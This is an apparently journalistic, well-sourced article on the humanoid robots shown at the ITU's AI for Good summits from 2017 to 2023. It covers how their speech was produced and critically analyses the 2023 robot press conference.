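# Humanoid robots at the ITU's AI for Good summits, from Sophia in 2017 to the 2023 press conference

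## The AI for Good summit and Sophia's appearance in 2017

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), based in Geneva, is the United Nations agency for digital technologies and is best known for technical standards. *Artificial Intelligence for Good sees development applications* (Cheney, 2017) quotes an entrepreneur who credited the ITU with helping to define 3G and 5G for mobile phones and thought it could do something similar for artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2017 the ITU has also run AI for Good, a series of summits on using AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims on poverty, hunger, health and other matters that UN member states adopted for 2030.

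The ITU has included humanoid social robots at several of its AI for Good summits. These robots have a human-like face or body and are built mainly to converse with people. David Hanson, founder of the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics, brought one called Sophia to the first summit in 2017. In a UN interview four months later, Scoop's *A Robot's 'Father' Discusses Progress in AI* (2017), he explained that calling Sophia "social" means its designers intend it to form relationships.

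### The first summit

The ITU organised the 2017 summit with the XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit that runs prize competitions for new technology, and twenty UN agencies were partners. It ran from 7 to 9 June at the ITU's headquarters. The ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017) recorded more than 500 participants in the building and 5,000 webcast connections. The organisers wanted to speed up the development of AI for problems such as hunger and disease, and to spread access to it. Most of the speakers' examples were unglamorous, such as forecasts of cholera outbreaks, arm bands that track whether a child is malnourished, and satellite pictures of crops in Kenya. After the plenary talks, delegates split into "breakthrough groups" to draft proposals.

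A notice in Crisis Response Journal (2017) advertised Sophia's presence before the summit opened. The timetable, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), does not list Sophia by name, but it lists David Hanson, whose company made the robot, among the four speakers at a one-hour plenary on the morning of 8 June. His is the only speaker's entry marked "(demo)". The ITU scheduled this demonstration in a session on privacy, security and ethics, which was meant to discuss an ethical framework and a code of conduct for the design, production and use of AI and robots.

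Saez (2017) described the session in *Experts Think Through Ethical, Legal, Social Challenges Of The Rise Of Robots*. Joe Konstan, a professor at the University of Minnesota, warned that programs that learn from data can perpetuate discrimination. Mady Delvaux-Stehres, a member of the European Parliament, asked who would be liable for a robot's actions and called for test protocols before robots reach the market. Hanson and Sophia then talked on stage, and the robot "appeared to be quite happy" to be there. Hanson told the audience that robot designers ultimately aspire to make robots "truly alive", though he granted that this was speculative and controversial.

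The ITU's report on the summit is less cautious. Its catalogue of AI applications includes an entry for "the Loving AI project" and Hanson Robotics, which describes the company's robots as having independent conversations and learning from their contact with people. The ITU did not qualify these claims, although how Sophia produced its answers was disputed and still is.

### What Sophia and Hanson told reporters

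Hanson and Sophia had already met the press on the summit's first day. Reuters' *Human-like robot Sophia bets she can "do a better job than Trump"* (2017) is video footage with a written list of shots and sound bites. In it, Sophia has a face modelled on the film star Audrey Hepburn, 60 facial expressions, a camera and microphone on its chest, and exposed wiring in its head. In one sound bite the robot says it does not want to "trick people into thinking I'm a human".

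In the longest sound bite, Sophia talks about ruling the world, in answer to a question that Reuters did not print. The robot said "I am not smart enough today", but that if it were upgraded to a wise and benevolent superintelligence, it could "help rule the world better than any humans alone". It then said the two sentences that Reuters carried into its written story. The first was "Today my artificial intelligence is kind of dumb", and the second expressed a hope that it could already do a better job than Donald Trump, then the US president. The full answer is a joke preceded by a disclaimer. Reuters presented the hope as a bet in its title and omitted the disclaimer.

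The robot's answers to the news agency AFP were more earnest. Larson (2017), in *AI 'good for the world'... says ultra-lifelike robot*, quoted it as saying that AI is good for the world and that "the pros outweigh the cons". On work, it said "we will never replace people, but we can be your friends and helpers". It predicted more company for old people and "endlessly patient teachers" for autistic children. Its one concession was that people should question the consequences of new technology. Larson wrote that Sophia "insisted" and "acknowledged", verbs that journalists use for human interviewees.

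Hanson was more cautious about jobs than his robot was. He told Larson that there were "legitimate concerns" about jobs and the economy, because automation tends to concentrate resources "in the hands of very few", though he too thought the harms were small compared with the benefits. In the same article, Larson cited studies estimating that up to 85 per cent of jobs in developing countries were at risk. Nobody in the article offers evidence that robots will never replace people.

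Hanson went much further on consciousness. Sophia was not conscious, but he expected that fully sentient machines, which feel and are aware, could emerge within a few years. He wanted guidelines discussed before the technology had "definitively and unambiguously awakened", and asked what would happen if the machine that woke up were running missile defence or the stock market. His remedy was to make machines care about people: "We need to teach them love." The nearest thing to an argument for his forecast is in Saez's account of the plenary, where Hanson suggested that machines could become really smart, and "their own being", if engineers added symbolic reasoning (the manipulation of explicit facts and rules) to the AI of the day. This conjecture doesn't explain why sentience would arrive within a few years, or why better reasoning would produce feeling.

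### What other speakers said about AI

Salil Shetty, the secretary general of Amnesty International, spoke to the same reporters and was much gloomier. In the Reuters footage, he compared the development of AI to a train rushing down a dark tunnel and said, "There is actually no driver at the wheel." He told Larson that AI was "a black box" with algorithms that nobody understands, and he doubted that people had meaningful control over the weapons known as killer robots.

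Shetty and Hanson both talked about control, but Hanson feared what a machine might do once it became conscious, while Shetty feared what companies, police forces and armies were doing with machines that nobody thought were conscious. Teaching robots love would not address Shetty's concern. According to the captioners' record of his plenary talk, ITU's *Transformations on the Horizon* (2017), he described two versions of the year 2037. In one, automation has replaced hundreds of millions of jobs with insecure work, and AI systems decide who gets health care. In the other, governments have banned fully automated weapons, and people can challenge AI decisions about them. He told the audience that he liked the idea of a conference on AI for good, but "the question is who is it good for".

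The scientists objected to Hanson's timetable. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, spoke in the same plenary as Shetty, on the afternoon before Sophia took the stage. "We are not nearly as close to strong Artificial Intelligence as many believe," he told the delegates. By strong AI he meant general intelligence like a person's, rather than skill at one narrow task. He said researchers had made real progress on perception, especially on recognising objects in pictures, but much less on common sense, language and reasoning. He said even perception was brittle, and showed a picture that a program had wrongly described as a refrigerator full of food and drinks, a mistake no healthy person would make.

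Two of Marcus's remarks apply directly to talking robots, although he did not mention Sophia. He saw exponential progress in narrow tasks such as chess, but none in general intelligence since Eliza, a 1960s program that imitated conversation with simple rules. Programs in 2017 could handle language only within narrow limits. Apple's assistant Siri, for example, could give the time of a film but could not answer general questions. He also listed domestic robots to care for the elderly among the things that people wanted but that AI was nowhere near strong enough to provide. Company for the elderly was one of the possible benefits mentioned in Sophia's answers to AFP.

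Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, one of the founders of deep learning, agreed that the field was "very, very far from 'human-level' AI", according to the ITU's report. He added that nearly all the impressive applications of the time relied on supervised learning, in which people label large numbers of examples and a program learns to reproduce the labels. Peter Lee, who ran AI research at Microsoft, said in the ITU transcript of the first morning that highly trained specialists had to build each system almost by hand, and that a system built for one job mostly failed at others. He conceded that people get "sucked in" to hype about AI and that the hype was partly justified, "but it is hype nonetheless". Margaret Chan, then head of the World Health Organization, doubted that a machine could ever imitate genuine human compassion, one of the traits Hanson hoped to build.

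Conversational programs have improved enormously since 2017, but Marcus, Bengio and Lee were describing the AI of that year, so their remarks applied to Sophia as reporters saw it then. Delegates who attended the first day's plenaries had heard good reasons to treat the robot's answers sceptically, but newspaper readers who read only about the robot had not.

### The publicity

According to the ITU's report, over 45 journalists attended, from outlets that included the BBC, Reuters, Euronews and Wired, and their coverage "reached over 100 million people" in an "overwhelmingly positive" tone. The report's media pages don't explain how the ITU arrived at the 100 million figure or judged the tone. Claims of reach often add up the whole audience of every outlet that ran a story, whether or not anybody read it, so the figure is best taken as the ITU's own estimate of potential readers.

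Sophia received a large share of the attention. Cheney thought the robot was perhaps the most photographed individual at the summit. *In the News* (2017), the ITU's list of press coverage, has some 65 headlines in about a dozen languages, and sixteen of them are about Sophia or "a robot". At least five of the sixteen use the "good for the world" line from the AFP interview. Audi, whose chief executive gave the opening keynote, gets about six headlines. The list also gives some reason to doubt that the tone was "overwhelmingly positive", since it includes a Council on Foreign Relations post asking for more attention to risks and a German headline to the effect that AI makes wars more likely.

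The ITU reported "over 3.1 million views" on Facebook for the summit and wrote that a Facebook Live segment had gone viral, with over 3 million people watching, though one person can account for several views. The segment may well have been the Facebook Live interview with Sophia that Cheney quotes, in which the robot said it hoped to "understand people better" as it got smarter, but neither account confirms this. Cheney gives no view count for the interview and does not name the page that broadcast it, while the ITU did not identify the viral segment and linked only to its general page of videos.

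### From New York to the pandemic break

The United Nations invited Sophia back within months, to a day-long meeting on sustainable development and rapid technological change at its New York headquarters on 11 October 2017. In the UN's own account, carried by Scoop as *At UN, robot Sophia joins meeting on artificial intelligence and sustainable development* (2017), the robot was "one of the panellists". Amina Mohammed, the deputy secretary-general, asked what the UN could do for people without internet or electricity. Sophia replied with a line from the novelist William Gibson, that the future is already here but unevenly distributed, and suggested that AI could help to distribute food and energy. The answer drew big applause, though it did not include any specific action for the UN. The summary by IISD (2017), a sustainable-development institute, gives the line as Sophia's reply without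 naming Gibson. In her opening speech, Mohammed argued that people, "not machines", should determine how technology influences society.

Two weeks later Saudi Arabia made Sophia a citizen, which no country had done for a robot before. *Saudi Arabia's Newest Citizen Is a Robot* (Korosec, 2017) reports that the announcement was made on stage at an investment conference in Riyadh. Sophia responded that it was "very honored and proud". Korosec mentions no rights or duties attached to the status. Before the end of the year, the UN Development Programme also gave the robot a title. In a later biography for one of its own events, ITU (2023) called Sophia the programme's "first robot Innovation Ambassador" and a household name.

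At the second summit, in May 2018, the programme, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2018), billed the robot as "Sophia - First Robot Citizen" and placed it on the demonstration stage during the first morning's coffee break. This was a less prominent slot than the previous year's ethics plenary, although Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization, posed for a photograph with the robot. A second humanoid, the European open-source research robot iCub, had the afternoon coffee break, and Alice, a Dutch robot for the care of old people, followed on the second day. The ITU had promoted all three in a press notice, *Global leaders in artificial intelligence and humanitarian action set to convene* (2018). The notice also lists the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia among the summit's gold sponsors, but does not link the sponsorship to Sophia's place on the programme.

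The ITU's advance notice for the 2019 summit, *3rd AI for Good Global Summit to showcase how AI will accelerate* (2019), mentions no humanoid. It lists a self-driving racing car, an exoskeleton, "avatar prototypes" and ElliQ, a tabletop social robot for the elderly that has no human face. The five speakers announced for the opening press briefing were all people. A humanoid may still have been on show, since the notice went out two months ahead and was not a full list of exhibits, but if so, the ITU did not use it to attract the press.

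The pandemic then stopped the gatherings in Geneva for three years. When the ITU announced in February 2023 that the summit would return that July, humanoids again featured prominently in the publicity. The Star's *Humanoid robots to take centre stage at UN meet on AI* reported that eight of them would be the star attractions. By April the number had grown to nine, and ITU (2023) was inviting reporters to question them at what it called the world's first press conference with humanoid social robots.

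## How the robots produced their answers

A robot that answers a question runs several programs in turn. One converts the spoken question into text, another supplies a reply, another reads the reply aloud, and others move the face and arms in time with the words. Talking robots share most of these steps and differ mainly in where the reply comes from, which may be a writer, a store of ready-made lines, a language model or a person at a remote console.

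### From microphone to moving face

*Sophia Robot* (Riccio, 2021), an article in the performance journal TDR, gives the most detailed account of these steps for Sophia. Thomas Riccio, a theatre professor in Texas, began writing characters for David Hanson's robots in 2005 and was creative director of Hanson's company until early 2019, so he is well informed but not detached. He quotes Audrey Brown, one of Sophia's first writers, on what happened when somebody spoke to the robot. Sophia sent an audio file over the internet to Google's servers, which transcribed the speech and returned it as a sentence in lower case without punctuation. This text went into the "chat script", a program on the robot that chose its words and gestures.

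Brown said that the transcription was the usual point of failure. The software favoured American English, and people in Britain sometimes faked American accents to get better responses. A question with three or four clauses was more than it could handle. Ben Goertzel, for some years the chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, had similar trouble in Hong Kong. In AI Podcast's *Sophia is not AGI*, an interview from the COVID-19 pandemic, he recalled that no speech recognition of the time could cope with local accents, so the robot "always sounded stupid, because it wasn't getting the right text". (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, another name for strong AI.)

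Once the chat script found a reply, a speech synthesiser turned it into sound. As Sophia spoke, more than 30 small motors, many attached to the inside of its face, moved the soft artificial skin. On Hanson's earlier robots, the writers put tags into the lines to trigger particular expressions, and Riccio says this method became the template for later machines.

All this takes a few seconds, and a motionless face would look broken, so Sophia moved its head, face and hands in programmed ways while the software searched, to maintain what Riccio calls "an illusion of thinking and feeling". The writers also prepared lines for questions that the software couldn't interpret. Hanson's Einstein robot might apologise and say it had been thinking about how black holes bend time and space. Sophia's character was eager and innocent, only a few years old and "still learning", and Riccio found that this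 made people forgive its mistakes.

### Where the words come from

The simplest source of a robot's answers is a prepared script. A person writes the lines and times the gestures, and the robot plays them back on cue without needing to recognise speech.

A traditional chatbot also speaks lines that a person wrote, but a program chooses among them during the conversation. The program uses a decision tree, a branching set of rules that sorts each incoming sentence by keywords and topic to find a group of suitable replies. "Hello, how are you?" leads to the greetings branch, which might hold ten or twenty responses. The program can vary its choice so that the robot does not sound repetitive.

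Both methods produce scripted answers, whereas a large language model generates its answers. The model is a program trained on a great deal of text, and it composes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Nobody writes the reply beforehand, although the robot's makers usually write a prompt, a standing instruction that sets the character the model plays.

A constructed example shows how the three can fail. Suppose a reporter asks a robot, "Will you destroy jobs?"

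When a robot's speech is prepared, the reporter submits the question in advance and a writer types an answer, such as "No, I was built to help people at work." An operator starts the line when the reporter stops talking, and the exchange goes smoothly. But if the reporter instead asks an unplanned question, such as "Which jobs will you destroy first?", the robot still gives the prepared answer, and its opening "No" doesn't fit the question.

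In a chatbot, a rule matches the words "you" and "jobs" together, and the robot speaks one of its stored lines about robots and work. In a noisy hall, the speech recogniser may mistake "jobs" for "dogs" and return "will you destroy dogs". The program has no rule for "dogs", so it uses the one for "destroy", and the robot tells a joke about the robot uprising.

A language model receives the question together with a prompt to be a friendly robot. It might produce the answer, "I see myself as a helper, so that people can concentrate on creative work." This answer is fluent and relevant, and a reworded question would get a reworded answer. But the model may have no information about what the maker plans to sell or which workers the buyers will dismiss. It has produced what a friendly robot would be likely to say, and a prompt to play a cynical robot could well produce the opposite answer.

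### Sophia's software

Quartz examined Sophia in November 2017, shortly after Saudi Arabia made the robot a citizen. Goertzel described three configurations. One was a research version without witty lines, which could answer simple questions such as whether a door was open. Another recited text that the staff had loaded, and used machine learning to match pauses and facial expressions to it. The last was a chatbot that looked at people, listened to them and chose a pre-written response, sometimes adding information from the internet such as the current price of a cryptocurrency. Goertzel thought Apple's Siri was the most similar well-known product. Experts who had read Hanson Robotics' published code agreed that Sophia was probably best described as "a chatbot with a face".

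The Verge's *Sophia the robot's co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017) likewise attributes most of the dialogue to a simple decision tree. Sophia used a good deal of AI, including more advanced techniques, to track faces, recognize emotions and control movement, but little of it to compose the sentences that reporters quoted.

Goertzel described the software again in a 2018 blog post, listing a "timeline editor" for prepared speeches, a chatbot with a large stock of template replies, and OpenCog, an experimental reasoning system that he hoped would lead to general intelligence. Most public appearances had used the timeline editor or the chatbot. Some media interviews also used the timeline editor, when the questions had arrived beforehand. He and Hanson preferred the modes in which they couldn't predict what the robot would say, but according to Riccio, about 90 per cent of Sophia's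 events were scripted at first. Later, the robot could switch between script and chatbot during an event.

A script can even pass for spontaneous banter if the human partner has rehearsed it too. Riccio directed such a scene for a graduation ceremony at the Rhode Island School of Design. Sophia asked the school's president, Rosanne Somerson, when it could start as a student. Somerson replied that there was an application process, and the robot explained why it would begin with drawing classes.

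Neither Goertzel nor Riccio says which mode Hanson used at the ITU in June 2017. Sophia's joke about Donald Trump most likely came from a prepared speech or a stored reply, given what Goertzel wrote about public appearances in general. Quartz was more definite about Sophia's conversations at the United Nations, saying the robot was "really being handed the lines", even if the software sometimes determined when it spoke them.

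The ITU's report of that year credited Hanson's robots with independent conversations in an entry on the Loving AI project. In the project's pilot study, which took place in the autumn after the summit, Sophia guided people through meditation. Goertzel wrote in his post that the study used a relatively simple chatbot script, which was good enough because the task was so narrow.

Hanson Robotics' *Sophia*, an undated page on the company's website, describes the robot as both "a human-crafted science fiction character" and a platform for research. In the robot's "hybrid mode", software generates some of the interactions and the company's writers script others, which are then "navigated semi-autonomously with human assistance". The company doesn't explain that phrase, but it suggests that a person helps to steer the conversation as it happens.

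Most of the page is in the first person, as though Sophia had written it, which makes the disclosure less clear. The reader learns that a test found the robot may have "a rudimentary form of consciousness", and just afterwards that humans help to build many of its "thoughts", and has to work out which of these statements belongs to the research and which to the fiction.

### The move to language models

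By the time of the podcast interview, Sophia's chatbot combined hand-written rules with neural networks that generated new replies. Goertzel had also left it talking to a newer Facebook chatbot for weeks. He said Facebook's chatbot produced a wider variety of fluent sentences but "rambles like mad", while Sophia's repeated its sentence patterns but could stay on topic for much longer. He thought neither understood what it was talking about.

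In 2023, Ameca, a robot made by the British company Engineered Arts, generated its answers with OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Will Jackson, the head of the company, told Taylor (2023), in *No, A.I. robot did not side-eye a question about killing people*, that the model took about two seconds to process a question and assemble a sentence. The engineers programmed the robot to break eye contact and look up to the left during this pause so that people would not think it had frozen. Some viewers of the 2023 press conference took the movement for an eye-roll. OpenAI has replaced GPT-3 several times since, so Jackson's account describes Ameca as it was that summer.

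Nadine, which resembles the Geneva professor Nadia Magnenat-Thalmann, has a better-documented system. In *Nadine* (2024), Kang, Ben Moussa and Magnenat-Thalmann describe a language model linked to a memory of earlier meetings with each person and to software that simulates emotions. For *Affective and Conversational Predictors of Re-Engagement in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), a study of how students responded to the robot, researchers removed the personal memory and simulated emotions to isolate the effect of its speech. They kept a fixed prompt, which told the model that it was a humanoid social robot named Nadine. The prompt also told it to speak in the first person, keep its replies short and adopt human-like preferences, so any likes it expressed to students resulted from that instruction.

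### The nine robots of 2023

The list of nine robots that the ITU issued in April 2023 differs slightly from the panel at the July press conference. In its report and photo captions, Gulf Times names seven of the listed robots: Sophia, Grace, Desdemona, Ameca, Ai-Da, Nadine and Geminoid. It also names Mika, an unlisted robot that Dictador (2023), a rum company, had promoted as the world's first humanoid AI chief executive. In the UN's *ITU / HUMANOID ROBOT PRESSER* (2023), a record of the official footage, the moderator announces "eight, sorry, nine" robots because "we have an extra one". If nine is right, at most one of the two remaining listed robots, 4NE-1 and Beomni (spelled "Beonmi" in the ITU's list), was on the panel.

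Two of the announced robots depend on remote control. *Exploring the potential of humanoid robots for social good*, Timoshenko's set of profiles for the ITU, calls Geminoid HI-2 a "tele-operated android" and suggests using it for remote lectures. The captions in Gulf Times also call it tele-operated but do not say whether an operator was speaking through it that day. A human pilot operates Beomni with help from an "AI brain", according to Tuvie's *Futuristic Beomni 1.0 Humanoid Robot Aims to Create Productive and Happier Workforce*.

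| Robot | Maker | Documented source of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | Hanson Robotics | Writers' scripts mixed with generated replies, according to Hanson Robotics; the mix on the day is not documented |
| Grace | SingularityNET and Hanson Robotics | Not documented |
| Desdemona | SingularityNET and Hanson Robotics | Not documented |
| Ameca | Engineered Arts | GPT-3, as Jackson told Taylor |
| Ai-Da | Aidan Meller | Not documented |
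| Nadine | University of Geneva | A language model by 2024, according to Kang and colleagues; not documented for 2023 |
| Geminoid HI-2 | Hiroshi Ishiguro Laboratories | "Tele-operated", according to Timoshenko; the source of its words is not documented |
| Beomni | Beyond Imagination | Not documented; a human pilot operates the robot |
| 4NE-1 | Neura Robotics | Not documented |
| Mika (not on the ITU's list) | Presented by Dictador | Not documented |

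Gulf Times reported that "many" of the robots had recently received the latest generative AI, but did not name them. Some of the robots with blank entries may therefore have used language models, but saying which would be a guess.

Newsday (2023) reported that the organisers didn't specify how far people had scripted or programmed the answers. A week later, ITU News' *Working together for a better AI future* described the event as "spontaneous, unscripted questions and answers". That may be accurate for the questions, but a chatbot can answer a spontaneous question with a line somebody wrote months earlier, and Sophia's makers say that the robot sometimes does this.

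### What a listener can infer

A reporter who asks a robot one or two questions can learn little about the system producing its answers, however fluent they are. Even Goertzel, who had worked on Sophia's software for years, said on the podcast that he couldn't tell within three or four minutes which of the three systems was running, although half an hour would have been enough.

A reply that addresses an unexpected detail of the question probably did not come from a fixed speech, though it could have come from a language model, a hidden operator or a lucky match in a decision tree. An identical reply to two different questions suggests stored text. Pauses are poor evidence of how a reply was produced, because a slow internet connection, a language model generating a reply and an operator typing may all look the same to the audience.

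The content of a reply is poor evidence of what the robot wants or expects. In June 2023 Ameca described robots that manipulate people without their knowledge, but it did so because somebody had asked it to imagine a "nightmare scenario". "Language models do not have emotions, or intentions either good or bad," Jackson told Taylor. A generated prediction about jobs may be right, but a listener would need other evidence to know that, as with a prediction written by a scriptwriter.

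Explaining how a robot produces its answers may not change what people believe about it. Goertzel recalled an experiment in Austin, Texas, in which visitors talked to Hanson's robot of the novelist Philip K. Dick while a man in another room controlled it. Even after the team introduced them to the operator, the visitors insisted that they had been talking to Dick. This is only one maker's anecdote, but it is a reason to doubt that a disclaimer at the start of a press conference would be enough. Whether a robot's answers are scripted is a question for its maker, because the robot's own reply would come from the same source as its other answers.

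## The robot press conference of 7 July 2023

The ITU followed its April announcement with an advisory. The press conference would run for an hour from noon on 7 July, and only accredited journalists could take part, in person or online. They could also meet the robots and their developers at a two-hour preview on 5 July, so some reporters may have tried out their questions beforehand, and the developers had a chance to learn what interested the press. No account mentions questions submitted in advance.

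The robots sat or stood on a podium, many of them beside the people who had built them. The moderator, Chris Cartwright, said the aim was to show the capabilities "and perhaps the limitations" of current robotics, and how it could support the Sustainable Development Goals. In the fullest transcript, published in Slashdot's *Nine AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Hold Press Conference at UN Summit*, a robot interrupts Cartwright just after the word "capabilities" to say "I'm sorry. I don't understand." Before the press conference began, one robot said, "What a silent tension," according to the AFP report in The Journal's *AI robots tell UN they could run the world* (2023). Neither account identifies the robot it quotes.

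The organisers asked reporters to speak slowly and clearly. They also said that any delays would come from the internet connection, not the robots, according to the Associated Press (AP) report that Newsday carried. PC Gamer's *Bizarroland UN press stunt sees AI robots lined up* dismissed this as "smoke-and-mirrors". The explanation was incomplete at best, since Ameca's language model needed about two seconds to compose an answer even with a good connection.

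### The "world's first" claim

In its April notice, the ITU called the event the world's first press conference with humanoid social robots. Read broadly, the claim is doubtful, because reporters had questioned Sophia at the ITU's own summit in 2017 and again that November at Web Summit, a technology conference. In a World Economic Forum (2017) article about the Web Summit encounter, the writer found Sophia sometimes slow or wrong but was impressed by its progress. Ai-Da had also taken questions in public, though in the British Parliament and not from the press. *A robot ‘artist’ makes history by answering questions in British Parliament* (Prakash, 2022) describes that session.

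A panel of humanoids facing a room of journalists may well have been new, and none of the accounts mentions an earlier one. But the ITU was inconsistent about what it claimed. Its later advisory said only "the UN's first". On the podium, Cartwright went back to "a world's first", although he specified a press conference with nine robots, and a week later ITU News used the broad version again. The news agencies did not make the claim themselves. AP wrote that the ITU had "billed" the event as a first, and the AFP caption in The Korea Times' *Robots say they won't steal jobs, rebel against humans* (2023) used the phrase "what was presented as".

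### Leadership, trust and poverty

A reporter opened by asking whether humanoid robots might govern better than people, given human leaders' "numerous disastrous decisions". Sophia replied that robots could lead "with a greater level of efficiency and effectiveness than human leaders". It said robots lacked the biases and emotions that can cloud decisions, and could process a lot of data quickly. Another robot said "Nice to see you" while Sophia was speaking.

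David Hanson, sitting beside Sophia, respectfully disagreed. He pointed out that "all of your data actually come from human beings", so it would contain human biases even if engineers tried to remove them. He then asked whether the best decisions might come from humans and AI cooperating. Sophia agreed that the two could create "an effective synergy", in which humans would supply emotional intelligence and creativity while "AI can provide unbiased data".

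Sophia no longer said that robots would be better leaders, but it repeated the claim about bias that Hanson had just corrected. Many readers of the coverage could not have noticed this. The UN shot list garbles the sentence as "AI can provide done by A that". DW's *Robots reassure humans at first AI press conference* (2023) includes Hanson's objection but quotes only the part of Sophia's reply about synergy. The AFP report in The Journal prints the "unbiased data" line without the objection.

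John Breeden, a technology journalist who watched online, blamed the reporter. In Nextgov's *What AI-powered robots have to say about their future with humanity* (2023), he argued that the remark about disastrous decisions had biased the answer, because generative AI tends to say what it seems the user wants to hear. That is plausible, although nobody asked Sophia a neutral version of the question for comparison. Hanson also asked a leading question and got the answer he was suggesting.

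A Reuters reporter asked Ameca whether people should be excited or scared by the rise of humanoid robots. Ameca said it depended on how people used them, and recommended both caution and excitement. Al Jazeera's reporter then began a question about AI becoming more powerful, but Ameca interrupted with a remark about new possibilities on the horizon. The reporter tried again, asking how humans could trust machines that might one day develop agendas of their own. "Trust is earned. Not given," Ameca replied, adding that transparency would help build it.

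The reporter asked how anyone could know that the robot would not lie. "No one can ever know that for sure," Ameca said, then promised always to be honest. Breeden found the reply about trust "surprisingly direct and well-reasoned". It was fluent, but it did not address the possibility that a machine has its own agenda, and a promise that nobody can check is little reason for trust. Will Jackson, Ameca's maker, was on the podium and could have explained what his company had done to test the robot's answers, but nobody in the transcript asks him about it.

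A reporter from a Spanish news agency asked how Ameca and Sophia would tackle poverty and inequality, which was the question closest to the summit's purpose. Sophia suggested investing in education, job training and infrastructure, then stopped mid-sentence and stood blinking. Ameca also suggested education. Cartwright passed the question to Grace, which proposed policies that promote "respect, inclusivity, and fairness" but did not mention poverty. None of the three gave an example of a policy that had worked or said what a robot could contribute.

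### Jobs

A reporter from Qatar asked whether the robots' existence would destroy human beings and, in particular, millions of jobs. Cartwright put only the part about jobs to Nadine, which responded by introducing its creator, Nadia Magnenat-Thalmann. She repeated the question: "Do you think you will destroy jobs?" Nadine answered, "No, I don't sing, but I can help with jobs." The speech recogniser had probably heard "think" as "sing". The answer also contradicted what Nadine had told a reporter the day before, when it said that it talked, sang and played bingo with residents (Reuters, *AI robots could play future role as companions in care homes*, 2023).

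The rest of Nadine's answer was more sensible. The robot said that AI could create new jobs "while also replacing some existing ones", and that automating mundane tasks would leave people free for more creative work. Grace, the nursing robot, was asked next and said flatly that it "will not be replacing any existing jobs". When its presenter, Ben Goertzel, asked, "Are you sure about that Grace?", the robot replied, "Yes. I am sure."

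Goertzel's question gave Grace a chance to offer a reason, but the robot offered none. AP's summary was that the robots would not take anyone's job away, which is true of Grace's answer but not of Nadine's. According to The Journal, ITU secretary-general Doreen Bogdan-Martin warned delegates at the same summit of a "nightmare scenario" in which AI put millions of jobs at risk and caused social unrest.

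### Regulation and feelings

AFP's reporter asked whether the robots' capabilities should be regulated globally, even if that limited their potential. Desdemona, the "rock star" robot, said, "I don't believe in limitations. Only opportunities," and invited everyone to "make this world our playground". SBS's *AI robots at world-first press conference have this message for you* reported nervous laughter in the room. Ai-Da said that many prominent voices in the field wanted some forms of AI regulated, and that it agreed. It named the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that May and warned about the technology. It also called for urgent discussion.

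AFP reported that the panel was "split" on regulation. Slashdot asked whether programs that put sentences together can really disagree. The different characters that the makers had given their robots are enough to explain the two answers. Desdemona performs with a band, and during the summit it chanted "the singularity will not be centralised" on stage in the foyer, referring to the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence outgrows human intelligence. Ai-Da's maker, Aidan Meller, had told The Guardian (2021) that he wanted to encourage public discussion of AI, and his robot called for discussion in Geneva.

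An Italian reporter asked Ai-Da and Desdemona what they felt when they painted or performed. Desdemona talked about love and understanding and again proposed making the world a playground. When its presenter simplified the question, it said being on stage was like "plugging into a power source beyond this world". Ai-Da replied, "I do not have feelings, like humans do. I am not conscious." It then said that it loved being around people who think differently, and ended, "I am glad that I cannot suffer." Loving and being glad are feelings, so the answer contradicts itself, but its opening was the plainest statement about machine consciousness that any robot made that day.

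### "Big moments" and rebellion

Asked what it would do as a journalist, Sophia said it would report overlooked stories and be unbiased. A Reuters reporter then asked when the robots expected their big moment, and whether they would soon "hit the mainstream". Ameca replied that it was constantly evolving, so who knew, and added, "As for hitting you, don't worry, I'm a friendly robot." It began a sentence about luck, a word that does not appear in the transcribed question, and broke off with its arm slowly sinking. ITU News opened its article on the summit with this exchange but left out the unfinished sentence.

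Cartwright put the same question to the others. Nadine said it was looking forward to the AI for Good summit, which was in its second and last day. Desdemona's presenter asked the robot when it would spread its message of "beneficial AGI" to every human on the planet. Desdemona announced an "AGI revolution", pronouncing the abbreviation "aggy", and mentioned a playground twice more. Ai-Da gave a short speech about art and the destructive uses of technology. Grace said it expected humanoid robots to reach their full potential in health care in the near future. Goertzel asked how soon, and Grace said five to ten years, without explaining where the figure came from.

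The reporter from Qatar needed four attempts to ask the last question. Ameca interrupted the first three with "What do you mean?", "What kind of future are you talking about?" and "Hi there. How can I help you?" On the fourth, the reporter asked whether Ameca intended to rebel against its creator. Ameca said it wasn't sure why anyone would think so. "My creator has been nothing but kind to me," it added, and said it was happy with its situation. As Cartwright tried to close the session, the robot told him there was no need to apologise.

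PC Gamer suggested that certain phrases were triggering the robots' responses before reporters had finished speaking. A simpler explanation is that the software treated a pause as the end of a question. If so, the request to speak slowly may have led to more interruptions, because slow speakers pause more often.

Only six of the nine robots answer questions in the transcript: Sophia, Ameca, Grace, Nadine, Desdemona and Ai-Da. Geminoid was on the podium next to Goertzel, according to a caption in The Korea Times, but the transcript has no answer from it. One possible reason is that a person operates Geminoid remotely, so an answer might have come from the operator, which would have been awkward at an event about AI. This is a guess, and the moderator may have run out of time. Statements about what "the robots" think are based on very few speakers. Two robots answered the question about jobs,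 two answered the one about regulation, and only Ameca answered the one about rebellion.

### Were the answers scripted?

ITU News used the phrase "spontaneous, unscripted", while AP noted that the organisers had not said how much was scripted. DW reported that the robots responded in real time. None of the three traced individual answers to their source. Nextgov reported that the ITU had released the unedited recording of about 40 minutes, but the recording doesn't show which program produced a sentence. The following analysis is therefore inferred from the wording of the answers.

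The mistakes are the best evidence that some robots composed their answers on the spot. No writer would prepare "No, I don't sing, but I can help with jobs", which combines a misheard word with a relevant reply. Ameca's reassurance about hitting people is a similar case. The makers' comments about the software also support this. Jackson said Ameca used GPT-3, and Magnenat-Thalmann told Reuters (2023) that Nadine had received the same model only the week before.

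Sophia is harder to judge, because Hanson Robotics uses both writers and generated replies. Its second answer on leadership took up Hanson's suggestion of cooperation but repeated the error he had just pointed out, which a writer would probably not have scripted. Sophia and Ameca also gave very similar answers on poverty, both recommending education and giving people the "resources they need" to succeed. Two teams of writers could have written the same platitude, but similar language models would easily produce it. Grace's replies have the same bland style, and its answer to Goertzel's follow-up about timing fits the question. This is weaker evidence, because Goertzel knew the robot and could have rehearsed with it.

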